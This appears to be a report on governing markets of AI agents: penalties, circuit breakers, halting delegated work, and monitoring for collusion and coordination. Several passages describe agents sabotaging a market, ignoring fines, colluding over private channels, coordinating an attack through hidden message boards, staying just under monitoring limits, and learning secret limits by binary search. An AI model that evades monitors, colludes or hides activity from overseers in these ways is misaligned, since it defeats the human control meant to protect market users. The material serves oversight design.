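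Contracts mostly hindered trade. Agents made only 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 without added rules, because each contract had to be proposed, reviewed, signed and carried out. Agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that came due. The simulator automatically applied a 6-point penalty, twice the value of consuming one unit. By the bond formula, this should have deterred cheating on a one-unit trade. Some of the breaches may have come from the scripted cheaters, which could not respond to a penalty, or from agents with nothing left to deliver.

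Under the punishment rule, an agent could spend 1 point to take 3 from another. Ng and Shen blame the rule's poor result on agents leaving others to do the punishing. That would explain why punishment did little good, but not why, before any cheaters arrived, honest agents earned 41% less than they did with no added rules. Another possible explanation is that agents punished the wrong targets. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents punish one another in a game about contributing to a common fund. Punishment did not increase cooperation at any model size tested, and models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters tended to punish the more generous contributors.

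Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Their attempts to break the mediator give a rough idea of how much results could vary by chance. They replaced the scripted cheaters with language models told to sabotage the market, and the first version raised honest agents' earnings by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs added useful trade, but chance could also explain the increase. The most damaging version reduced earnings by 13% by mentioning real trades in private messages, making up selfish motives for them, and sending tempting offers. The mediator's 15% lead over the second-best rule is about as large as these changes, but the losses under the court and punishment rules are much larger.

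### When a penalty does not deter

A penalty works only on an agent that wants to avoid it. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) put ten agents running a Grok model in a simulated town where they could work, vote, steal, threaten, punch and burn down buildings. One study tested each version of the rules in five runs of three simulated days each.

| Rules | All crimes | Crimes by agents other than the main offender |
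|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 |
| Penalty if a report is proven, which often fails | 267 | 18 |
| Penalty if a report is proven from a signed record of every action | 260 | 9 |
| Software refuses the action | 0 | 0 |

Penalties did not reduce the total number of crimes, but most of the crimes came from one agent, whose profile included an instruction to provoke conflict. That agent treated being reported as more conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when penalties were possible, which may be a sign of deterrence, although there were few runs. Victims also reported few crimes, partly because they had to go to a police station. In a later study they could report from anywhere, and the signed record proved 92% of their reports. Even then, a penalised agent typically committed another crime within one simulated hour.

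The zero in the table is no surprise, because the software is designed to block the crime. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the system they tested, though they registered their predictions in advance and published every run. Software can block an action only if it can check whether the action breaks a rule. It can block a forbidden payment, but not a misleading financial summary, which an operator would have to deter in some other way.

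Penalties also depend on an honest enforcer. When the organisation running the town cheated and made 55 false reports against innocent agents, its system upheld them all. With bonds at stake, each report could have cost an innocent owner its deposit.

Fines combined with warnings and advice were the only monetary measure in these studies that clearly changed how language-model agents behaved. Mediation and refusal changed outcomes more reliably because they removed the opportunity to misbehave. SWARM's taxes and charges mostly moved money, but its agents were scripted and could not have changed their behavior in response. None of the experiments tested a bond put up by an agent's owner. An agent instructed to cause trouble may ignore a fine, but an owner who loses $10,000 can rewrite the instructions or withdraw the agent.

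## Circuit breakers: when to slow or stop a network of agents

Fines and bonds take effect only after someone has detected misconduct, and a fast-moving group of agents can do a lot of harm before then. Circuit breakers are meant to slow or stop the group before anyone knows what is wrong. Tomašev and colleagues take the idea from stock exchanges, which have used circuit breakers since 1988 with mixed results.

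### Halts on stock exchanges

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 22.6%. US exchanges responded with a rule that closed the market for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points in a day and for two hours if it fell 400. Those falls amounted to 12% and 19% at the time, but much smaller percentages as the Dow rose. The exchanges raised the limits to 350 and 550 points in 1997, but these were still too low. That October, trading stopped for 30 minutes after a fall of 4.54%, which the Dow had matched or exceeded on 11 earlier days since 1945. A second halt ended the day 24 minutes after trading resumed. In 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the limits at 10%, 20% and 30%.

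Those limits were too wide to halt trading during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell about 9% in 13 minutes, without reaching 10%, and rebounded within minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a much smaller breaker at the Chicago exchange CME paused one futures contract for five seconds, after which selling eased and prices began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped steady the market, even though the selling program that regulators blamed for the crash kept running for more than five minutes afterwards.

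The present US rules date from 2012 and use the S&P 500, a broader index.

| Fall from the previous day's close | Response |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | Another 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Market closes for the day |

Individual shares have their own breakers. According to the US regulator's guide *Stock market circuit breakers*, trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price moves to the edge of a set band and stays there for 15 seconds.

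The 7% halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, including one second after the market opened on 16 March. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concludes that the halts calmed the market without causing harm. Prices became less volatile after each one, and the index never fell by 13%, although it fell by as much as 12.18%. The group consisted of exchanges, the industry's self-regulator and trading firms, and it could not observe how the same days would have gone without halts. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* quotes the MIT finance professor Hui Chen, who saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the halts and thinks the market would probably have been fine without them.

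China had a much worse experience. Under a rule that took effect in January 2016, a 5% fall in an index of 300 large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. According to SHINE's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*, on 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the 15-minute halt began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33 p.m., about six minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed, according to DW. The regulator withdrew the rule that night. Its spokesman denied that the rule was the main cause of the slump but admitted that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Analysts thought the two limits were too low and too close together.

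### Whether a halt calms trading or hastens the fall

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, which pushes prices towards the threshold that triggers it. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) derives it from a model in which investors dislike holding shares they cannot sell. The paper also examines US index futures from 2013 to 2020 and finds that volatility, trading and the likelihood of further falls rose as the market approached a threshold.

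Other researchers disagree. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) lists 33 studies, of which 21 found the effect and 12 did not. The evidence is stronger for shares than for futures. Even the two listed studies of China's 2016 halts reached opposite conclusions. Most studies also lack a good comparison, because markets close to a halt are usually in trouble for other reasons. Research by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade body, found that traders held back before the March 2020 halts.

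*Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) provides the evidence closest to a market of software agents. It examines 3,271 short halts on two European exchanges at different levels of high-frequency trading, in which programs trade within fractions of a second. Trading slowed as prices neared the limit that triggers a halt, whatever the share of high-frequency traders. But those programs followed narrow strategies, whereas an agent paid for each finished job could work out that it should hurry before a pause.

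The evidence on what happens after a halt is somewhat better. In *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (2020), Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues studied a sample of 10,000 shares and other instruments on EU exchanges. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, though the gap between buying and selling prices widened. They explain that halts work best on swings caused by panic or a temporary lack of buyers, and only delay a fall caused by real news. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) used a market simulation and found that halts limited falls caused by mistaken orders, but it cautions against extending that result to other causes.

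The same distinction would apply to agent markets. A burst of messages might come from a software fault, which a pause would contain, or from thousands of clients ordering reports on the day companies publish their results. In the second case, a pause would interrupt the market when many people need it.

### How a breaker would work among agents

Tomašev and colleagues suggest several possible triggers for a halt: a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in the rate at which agents create new tools. The response should match the size of the problem. The table applies this, using invented thresholds, to a market for financial reports that normally carries 10,000 messages a minute.

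| Messages a minute | Automatic response |
|---|---|
| 20,000 | Raise the fee for each message |
| 30,000 | Limit how many messages the busiest agents can send |
| 50,000 | Quarantine the agents or sub-market where the surge began |
| 100,000 | Pause all non-essential activity |

Each response needs time to work before the next one takes over, and China's rule did not allow that time. If traffic doubles every 20 seconds, it rises from 30,000 to 50,000 messages in about 15 seconds and passes every threshold in the table in 46 seconds. The fee would probably do little in that time, because agents would have to notice the new price and change their plans. A rate limit works immediately because the market's software refuses the extra messages.

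Any halt would also alert people, who would work out what had happened and contain it before full operation resumed. They could not be the ones to start it. Suppose that a harmful behaviour begins with one agent and the number of affected agents doubles every 20 seconds. After *t* seconds there are

2^(*t*/20)

affected agents. A halt after one minute finds 8 of them, while a halt after five minutes finds 32,768. In a market of 1,000 agents, the behaviour would reach everyone in about 200 seconds, so a five-minute response would protect nobody.

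Manual steps easily take this long. In March 2020, CME staff had to halt futures trading by hand after hearing about each stock market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged some 4,400 contracts in total during these delays on the four days with halts. The same delay would multiply the number of affected agents by eight.

Real incidents can be much slower. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face over three days. If their number had grown at a constant percentage rate, it would have doubled about every seven and a half hours, leaving plenty of time for a person to act. Staff had already seen agents using the message board but had not understood what it meant. A faster way to halt the agents would not have helped without a rule to stop them when such a board appeared.

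### How much slowing down is enough

A full pause is not always necessary. Let *c* be the number of other agents that an affected agent contacts each minute, *p* the chance that a contact passes the behaviour on, and *d* the number of minutes for which the agent stays active. The average number of agents it affects is

*R* = *c* × *p* × *d*.

The behaviour spreads if *R* is above 1 and dies out if *R* is below 1. A rate limit lowers *c*, and faster quarantine lowers *d*. The table shows the effects of both measures when *p* is 0.1.

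| | Contacts a minute | Minutes active | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Rate limit only | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Faster quarantine only | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Both | 1 | 5 | 0.5 |

Without a response, one agent affects four others, those affect 16, and the fifth round alone adds 1,024. With both measures, each affected agent leads to an average of one more, counting all the agents further down the chain. So if the breaker slows the network when 1,000 agents have picked up the behaviour, about 1,000 more will pick it up before the spread ends.

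The result depends heavily on *p*. In Vaid's experiments, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If *p* were 0.9, the same two measures would leave *R* at 4.5, and the behaviour would keep spreading. The formula also assumes that agents meet one at a time, but one entry in a shared record can reach every agent that reads it. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a survey of medical agents, reports that groups sharing one pool of information are the most vulnerable to spreading errors, while decentralised groups absorb local errors better. Closing a contaminated record might therefore help a market more than limiting private messages.

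### Stopping work that an agent has delegated

Stopping an agent does not stop the work it has delegated to others. If an overseer halts Agent A, the orchestrator in the financial-report example, Agent B may keep searching and Agent D may keep running code. Both may also have delegated work to other agents. If each agent delegates to three others, a job with three levels of delegation involves 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 agents, and halting Agent A leaves the other 39 running.

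Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track every process an agent starts or delegates, so that an overseer can stop them all. The agents could not reliably supply this information themselves. Under A2A, a protocol many agents use to hand over work, Agent A sees the status of the job it gave to Agent D but not of the jobs Agent D passed on. The market would have to number each new job, record which earlier job it came from, and reject any job without this record.

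A stop order can also get lost, or an agent can ignore it. The market could therefore grant permission to work for only 30 seconds at a time and renew it while the original job remains active. Once an overseer stopped that job, all 39 remaining agents would lose access to the market's tools within 30 seconds. If each agent instead renewed the permission of those it had hired, the last ones could keep working for 90 seconds, because the halt would pass down three levels. Neither method can recall an email that an agent has already sent or stop a program it has started on a computer outside the market.

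Halting agents partway through a task can leave their work inconsistent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) cites a travel-booking system in which parallel bookings conflicted after a flight cancellation. The system had no way to undo the bookings or check whether they still fitted together. In a market for reports, a halt could come after Agent C has corrected a company's revenue but before Agent D has recalculated the profit. Anyone reading the shared records during the pause would see figures that do not match.

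### Restarting safely

Before a restart, the market has to return to a consistent state. It could go back to the last point at which all the figures agreed and repeat the work from there. Actions in the outside world need a separate check, because if an agent was paying a supplier when the market halted, repeating that step might pay the supplier twice.

The backlog that builds up during a pause is another hazard. If 1,000 agents each keep producing ten messages a minute during a 15-minute pause, 150,000 messages will be waiting when it ends. Releasing them all at once would exceed the highest threshold in the table above and trigger another pause. If the market instead accepted 15,000 messages a minute, 10,000 of them new, it would clear the backlog in 30 minutes.

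Stock exchanges deal with this by collecting orders during the halt and matching them in an auction when trading resumes. They also reopen in stages. Since October 2020, CME has reopened its main index futures five minutes before the stock market, so that traders have a price to go by. An agent market could open one sub-market first and see whether the problem returns.

Exchanges also test market-wide halts four times a year. While preparing for a test in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure. The MWCB Working Group recommended that important trading firms take part in at least one test a year. An agent market would have more reason to run tests, because its halts would depend on software from many owners, some of whom might never have stopped their agents in the middle of a job.

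Slowing or stopping a network of agents doesn't help if the cause of the problem remains. When traffic from OpenAI's agents crashed their shared software service, the crash acted as an accidental circuit breaker. But OpenAI restarted the tests within days, before anyone had worked out why the crash happened, and new message boards soon appeared.

### Tests of halts on agents

The most direct measurement comes from SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt's simulation of market rules. Its breaker freezes an agent for several periods if the agent collects too many violations or if its running harm score, an estimate of how likely its interactions are to be bad, exceeds a limit. The researchers tested five harm-score limits in the strict market, which had seven scripted agents, and ran each five times.

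| Limit on an agent's harm score | Average harm score of the market | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (strictest) | 0.335 | 38 |
| 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| 0.65 | 0.327 | 147 |
| 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

Compared with the loosest setting, a limit of 0.35 lowered harm by 8% and welfare by 26%. The strictest limit, 0.20, cut welfare by 74% and slightly raised harm, probably because it also froze honest agents. In a separate check of the scoring formula, honest agents had an average harm score of about 0.26, which is between those two limits. A limit between the scores of good and bad agents can separate them, while a stricter one mostly stops trade. The two loosest limits gave identical results, which suggests that no agent's score crossed them.

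The harm score is an average per accepted interaction, so it does not reflect harm avoided when a halt reduces the number of interactions. Total harm may therefore have fallen by more than 8%. However, scripted agents cannot learn from being frozen, and the best limit would differ in a market with other agents or another way of scoring them.

In another SWARM scenario, four of the eight agents set out to cause harm. Two of these could adapt in a limited way, by behaving well for a while after a freeze and then exploiting others again. The breaker and the other safeguards eventually ended all trade. This kept the harmful agents from doing more damage, but it would also suit an attacker who wanted to shut the market down.

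Tests on language-model agents are scarce. *AgentForesight* (2026) presents a small model that reads each step of a group's work and either lets it continue or raises an alarm, so that an operator can halt the job when a decisive error first appears. The model is designed for coding, mathematics and web tasks. The paper warns that agents could learn to hide errors behind text that looks good to the model. *CASPIAN* (2026) describes a system that detects attacks as they spread among agents and traces where they came from. Both systems mainly help operators decide when to stop. Neither paper shows whether a large group would stop cleanly, with all its delegated work, and restart without repeating the fault.

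Some experiments have combined suspensions with other measures. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested fines against collusion, but suspensions were too rare in that test to show their separate effect. Large emergency stops have so far been manual, as when OpenAI withdrew the main model behind the Hugging Face attack.

### Secret limits and predictable rules

An agent that knows a circuit breaker's limit can stay just inside it. SWARM included agents written to do this, called "threshold dancers". The market with three of them produced the highest welfare of the seven scenarios, 355, but had a harm score of 0.353 and failed the researchers' safety criteria in every run. Aiersilan and Savitt describe these agents as operating just under a limit of about 0.35, but the breaker in that scenario was set to 0.80. The market also had a different mix of agents from the others. For both reasons, the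 scenario illustrates the weakness but does not measure how much harm it adds.

Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to do the same, for example by spacing out a burst of transactions. They want trigger conditions that change over time and that agents cannot see, as with a financial audit. Agents would soon discover a secret limit that never changed. If the limit were between 1 and 1,024 messages a minute, an agent could find it in ten attempts by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, and then tell every other agent.

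A random limit is harder to learn. Suppose the market picks a new limit every minute, anywhere between 60 and 140 messages. An agent that sends 99 messages a minute, which would be safe under a fixed limit of 100, has a 49% chance of crossing the limit each minute and is almost certain to cross it within ten minutes. But an honest agent with a single busy minute of 80 messages has a 25% chance of being frozen.

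Financial research offers arguments for and against disclosing the limits that trigger a halt. Sifat and Mohamad describe a model by the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam in which well-informed traders temporarily withdraw to avert a halt they see coming, which leaves fewer people to trade with. He suggested that regulators add some randomness. Guillaumie and colleagues note that full disclosure of the limits may have encouraged the rush to sell in China. They also warn that traders who do not know how long a halt will last may be unwilling to trade, which could prolong the disruption. They found no clear evidence for either policy, and Clapham saw no magnet effect with disclosed or undisclosed limits.

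The two arguments concern different parts of the rule, so a market could partly satisfy both. It could vary the exact trigger and keep it hidden, but publish how long each kind of halt lasts, what happens to unfinished work and how an owner can appeal. Owners could then prepare for a halt without being able to tell their agents how to avoid one.

### False alarms and essential services

A breaker that checks the market every minute runs 1,440 checks a day. If 0.1% of those checks wrongly trigger it, it will cause about 526 false alarms a year. With a 15-minute pause each time, the market would be closed for an average of about 22 minutes a day. If a real emergency occurred once a year, staff would see hundreds of false alarms for each one and might begin restarting the market without investigating.

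Requiring two warning signs at once would reduce false halts. If each had a 0.1% false alarm rate and they were independent, a false halt would occur about once in two years. The real improvement would be smaller because warning signs often rise together. A busy day, for example, increases both the number of messages and the use of computing power. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence that a market has stopped working properly instead of relying on price alone. A theoretical study, *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, likewise finds that a halt based on volatility causes less of a magnet effect than one based on price. Among agents, a sharp rise in failed or repeated requests might be a better reason to halt than heavy traffic.

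The cost of stopping should also determine how much evidence a halt requires. Suppose a full pause costs users $100,000 and would prevent $5 million of harm in a real emergency. The pause is worthwhile if the chance of a real emergency is above 2%. A rate limit that costs $2,000 and prevents 80% of the harm is worthwhile if that chance is above 0.05%. This is the main argument for tiered responses, which let the market's operators take cheap precautions on weak evidence and save expensive ones for strong evidence.

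Pausing a network can cause harm that is hard to express in dollars. If a hospital relied on agents to check prescriptions, a pause could injure patients. Tomašev and colleagues would exempt essential activity from a full halt but do not explain how to decide what counts as essential. Owners would have a reason to call their agents essential, and a dangerous agent with that label would keep working during the halt.

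Exempting an agent from a halt may also fail to keep its service running. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when the main exchange for a share halted, trading almost stopped on other exchanges that were still open, because investors were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. Similarly, an exempt hospital agent could not do its job if it depended on a drug database run by an agent that had stopped. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* treats backup routes and circuit breakers as basic parts of the design of medical agent systems. The hospital would need another source of drug data, or staff who could take over, and would have to test this backup before a halt.

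### Emergency limits on fast growth in capability

The hardest case for a circuit breaker is a network that is rapidly gaining abilities. Tomašev and colleagues worry that a sudden gain in collective ability could help agents gain more, until people could no longer control the result. The barriers between sub-markets are meant to slow this process. If a group still crosses certain thresholds, the market would quarantine it and restrict its resources. Possible warning signs include a group taking over much of the available computing power, an agent quickly creating new agents, or a sudden jump in success on standard tests. In an emergency, operators could disable the most dangerous tools, such as those that let agents modify themselves, and slow all communication between agents.

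A limit on each agent would be easy to get around. Suppose the market allows each agent to create three others an hour, and one agent creates only two. If every new agent does the same, the group triples every hour and reaches 6,561 members after eight hours, although no agent has exceeded its limit. The market would need to count together all agents that descend from the same agent or belong to the same owner.

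A jump in test results is also ambiguous, because an ordinary upgrade to a model that many agents share could cause one. The operator could halt the network only when no planned upgrade explains the jump, but a planned upgrade might itself make the network dangerous.

After a software fault, people can find the error, correct it and check that it has gone before restarting the network. This procedure doesn't fit well when a network was stopped because it became more capable, since there may be nothing to repair and the agents may be doing their jobs better than before. While the market's users waited for it to reopen, someone would have to decide whether the new abilities were acceptable.

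## Monitoring the behaviour of the group

To judge whether a network's new abilities are acceptable, people need to know what the network is doing. Developers now mostly monitor one agent at a time. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical arrangement, in which one frontier agent reviews the actions another takes and the reasoning it writes to plan them. But Anderson, citing work by Makins and colleagues, notes that reading each agent's record separately can miss harm that is visible only when the records are combined.

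Some patterns can't be seen in any one agent's record. Suppose one agent pays a second $100 for data, the second pays a third $98 for analysis, and the third pays the first $97 for advice. Each agent's record contains an ordinary sale and an ordinary purchase, so someone has to combine all three to see that nearly all the money returned to the first agent.

### From records to a graph

Tomašev and colleagues want the market to track interactions, payments, dependencies and flows of information continuously. People could not keep up with this volume, so software would do most of the work. The data would come from the verified identities and logs that the market requires of its members.

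| Input | What it can reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | Who works with whom, and on what | Whether the agents did what they discussed |
| Payments | Who depends on whom for income, and where money collects | Work and favours that agents exchange for free |
| Tool calls | What each agent did, and which files and services it shares with others | Why it did it |
| Computing use | Which groups are growing or gathering resources | What the computation is for |

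The software turns these records into an interaction graph by drawing a point for each agent and a line between any two that dealt with each other during a set period. It gives each line a direction and a weight, such as the number of messages or dollars. In the financial-report example, a thick line would run from Agent C to Agent D, because C sends D all its figures, and there might be no line between Agents B and D.

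Monitoring software that tracks only direct contact between agents can miss connections between them. OpenAI's agents left their messages in a service for installing software, so a graph of direct messages would have shown hundreds of unconnected points. The monitoring software should therefore also link two agents when one reads a file that the other wrote. This adds many meaningless links, since 500 agents may read the same public file, but the monitoring software could give more weight to files that few agents use.

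Two calculations then identify a dense, stable cluster. Density is the share of possible pairs of agents that are in contact. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so if 36 are in contact, the density is 80%. By comparison, a market of 1,000 agents with 5,000 pairs in contact has a density of only 1%. Stability is the overlap in a cluster's membership from one week to the next. If 12 agents belong to the cluster in at least one of the two weeks and eight belong in both, the overlap is 67%.

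Methods for finding such clusters come largely from the study of human social networks, and Tomašev and colleagues expect them to need changes. Unlike people, agents can be deleted and restarted, or can copy themselves. If a company replaced its ten agents with new copies overnight, the overlap would fall to zero even though the same work continued. The operator could count all of an owner's agents as one point, but it would then miss the structure inside a company that runs thousands of them.

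### Suspicious patterns and their innocent explanations

Software can find circular payments by comparing turnover with the change in each agent's balance. The three agents above paid out $295 in total, yet no balance changed by more than $3. A baker, a carpenter and a tailor who buy from one another would produce the same pattern, so an investigator has to check whether the agents delivered anything of value.

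Matched prices are harder to interpret, because fierce competition can produce them too. The operator can learn more when one seller's costs change. If they fall by $2, that seller could usually win every customer by cutting its price slightly. If it leaves its price unchanged, the sellers may be colluding, with or without an agreement. The operator can only run this test if it knows each seller's costs, which firms prefer to keep secret.

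Another approach is to look for pairs of agents that deal with each other too often. Aiersilan and Savitt built a rule of this kind into their simulator, SWARM. Suppose one agent starts 10% of the market's 10,000 daily contacts and another receives 5% of them. If agents picked partners at random, the first would contact the second about 50 times (10,000 × 0.10 × 0.05), so 200 contacts would stand out. But real agents don't pick partners at random. Agent D gets figures from Agent C all day because that is its job, so it would be fairer to compare them with other pairs in the same two roles.

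To detect sudden shifts, a monitoring system should compare each agent's behaviour with its own past. If an agent normally sends 200 messages an hour, with a standard deviation of 20, 300 messages is five standard deviations above normal. If many agents change on the same day, the cause may be a model upgrade.

### Signs of patchwork AGI

A patchwork of agents has no release date, so no one can test it before release. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose signs to watch for in a running network.

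| Proposed sign | What an operator could measure now | Baseline it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks across many fields that the group routinely solves and no member can | Success on a fixed set of tests, for a few chosen groups | Each member's success alone, with the same tools and total computation |
| Fast growth in the number and difficulty of such tasks | The same tests, repeated every month | Growth in the members' own abilities |
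| Persistent clusters with heavy traffic | Density and stability, in a market that records all dealings | Clusters among ordinary teams of similar size and trade |

Establishing that no member can do a task takes a lot of testing. An agent that fails ten times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 3% takes about 100 consecutive failures. The operator would have to repeat this for every member and task. Each lone agent would also need as much computation as the whole group, since extra computation explains much of teams' advantage in experiments.

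No one could test every possible group, because twenty agents can form 1,048,555 groups of two or more. An operator could test only the groups that already work together, which would cover the current market but might miss a combination that a better orchestrator would discover.

The definition is also a problem, because almost any division of access would meet the first half of the test. If one agent has the password to a database and another can run code, the pair can analyse the database and neither can do so alone. The test therefore depends mostly on the requirement of breadth. Tomašev and colleagues ask for enough fields to reach "a general-intelligence threshold", but do not name the fields or set the threshold. The financial-report team would qualify in one field.

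Growth is easier to measure, but operators can easily misread it. Suppose a group's score on a fixed test rises from 50% to 65% in six months, while its best member's score rises from 40% to 60%. The group's lead over its best member, which depends on working together, has halved from ten points to five. An operator who tracked only the group's score might conclude that a patchwork was forming when the individual models had improved. The rise could still be dangerous, but testing single models would reveal most of it.

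A market could look for persistent clusters of agents from its first day, because finding them requires no tests of ability. They are also the weakest evidence, since a payroll service would form a dense, stable cluster with heavy traffic for years. On the open web, nobody has the records needed to map the connections between agents. Tomašev and colleagues would pay most attention to a sudden jump in problem-solving that coincides with growing resources and closer coordination. If general capability arrived gradually, they would monitor trends as well as fixed thresholds.

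### A statistical measure of acting together

A graph shows that agents are in contact, but not whether they behave as a unit. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tests a way to measure this using a guessing game. Each agent picks a whole number, and the numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot talk, see one another's guesses or find out the group's size. If they all react the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so to succeed, some have to keep their guesses steady while others adjust theirs.

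Let *V* be the group's error in one round, *V*′ its error in the next, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ the agents' guesses in the first of those rounds, each measured from an equal share of the target. With *I* again standing for how much one quantity reveals about another, the score is

*I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)].

A positive score means that the state of the group as a whole predicts the group's next step better than the sum of the separate predictions from each member.

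Two coin games illustrate the score. In one, two players show heads or tails at random, except that if they match in the first round they always match, and if they differ they always differ. Whether they match now determines whether they match next time, but neither player's coin alone gives any information about it, so the score is 1 − 0 − 0, or one bit. In the other game, both players show the same side and repeat it in every round. The pair's choice predicts its next choice perfectly, but so does each player's choice alone, so the score is 1 − 1 − 1, or minus one bit. A monitor based on this score could therefore miss copies of one model all making the same mistake.

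Riedl ran 600 games with groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents and compared each group's score with scores from scrambled versions of its data, made either by swapping guesses between agents or by shifting each agent's guesses in time. Only about 3.5% of the games were individually significant at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. The pooled result was highly significant (p < 10⁻¹⁶), presumably because many groups scored slightly higher than their scrambled versions. This is good evidence that such groups tend to have joint behaviour, but a monitor has to judge one group at a time, and the score is far too weak for that.

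The agents' instructions also affected the results. A third of the groups received plain instructions, a third received instructions that gave each agent a persona, and a third received an added request to think about what the other agents might do. A second measure tested how well three agents' guesses together predict the group's next error. Only the groups with the added request scored reliably above zero on this measure, but they were not significantly more successful at the game. Groups were more successful when their agents both duplicated some of one another's information and contributed some of their own, but neither helped by itself.

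Three other capable models gave broadly similar results, but the small Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to coordinate. The study tested only one game, in which the group's error is easy to define. An open market has no obvious equivalent of *V*, and a high score could come from either a cartel or a good team of analysts.

### Audits for collusion

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in both what agents say and what they do. The agents share out software jobs, move supplies between hospitals or schedule meetings, and are supposed to get the best result for everyone. Because the researchers know the value of every choice, they can calculate an agent's regret, which is how much more it could have gained by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. The colluders' advantage is the other agents' average regret minus their own average. If two colluders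 average 2 and the rest average 5, the advantage is 3. A language model also reads the conversations and scores them for collusion from 0 to 5.

In the main test, the researchers gave two agents a private channel but did not suggest collusion. They compared this with the same task without the channel, for 19 models.

| | Private channel only | Private channel and instructions to favour the pair |
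|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose at all | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models in which the conversation score rose by a point or more | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The first figure may reflect chance, although the paper's main text counts it as collusion in action. An advantage that varied at random would rise in about half the models. Across all 19, the average rise was 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the private channel may have had no effect on what agents did. The conversation score rose reliably, by 0.51 points. The channel made agents talk more like colluders without clearly helping them gain an advantage, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". They later ran one model, GPT-4.1-mini, 50 times and found a significant advantage of 2.18, but they had picked that model because its first result was high.

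A model's words also did not predict its actions, as the correlation between the two measures across models was slightly negative and not significant. A monitor that reads only messages would raise alarms about plans that have no effect, and one that looks only at results could miss the planning stage, when there is still time to step in.

The harm from collusion also depends on which agents collude. In the hospital task, the researchers told some agents to damage the overall result. On a scale from 0 (best possible outcome) to 1 (worst), the loss was 0.16 to 0.30 when the saboteurs included the agent that hands out supplies, and 0.07 to 0.20 when they did not. When a colluding group that included the supplier pursued its own interests instead, the loss was 0.04 to 0.09, about the same as with no collusion. A monitor that tracked only the hospitals' overall performance would have missed this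 collusion. Nakamura and colleagues recommend stricter checks on agents with this much influence. In their tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared data both reduced collusion significantly.

The largest obstacle to using this method in a market is that the auditor must already know which agents to examine. Six agents form only 15 pairs, but 1,000 agents form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. The auditor would also lack a known best solution from which to calculate regret. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues avoided needing one by looking for market division in public output data, although they had only two firms to watch. Aiersilan and Savitt point to *Audit the Whisper* (2025), a method for finding hidden channels that keeps false alarms below a guaranteed rate.

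### A thousand false alarms a day

That guarantee is valuable because harmful episodes are probably rare. Imagine a market with a million group episodes a day, such as a team producing one report, of which ten are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It finds nine of the ten, but it also flags about 1,000 harmless episodes, so staff receive 1,009 alerts and fewer than 1% are real. In general, if a share *s* of episodes is harmful and the detector catches a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, the share of alerts that are real is

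*ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

At ten minutes each, the alerts would take about 168 hours a day to investigate, which is the work of 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Catching the tenth harmful episode would hardly change this. For half the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag only one harmless episode in about 111,000 instead of one in 1,000.

A second check is a more practical solution. The table assumes that it confirms 90% of the real alerts.

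| | Alerts a day | Real ones | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First detector only | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
| Second check wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms | 18 | 8.1 | 45% |
| Second check wrongly confirms half of false alarms | 508 | 8.1 | 1.6% |

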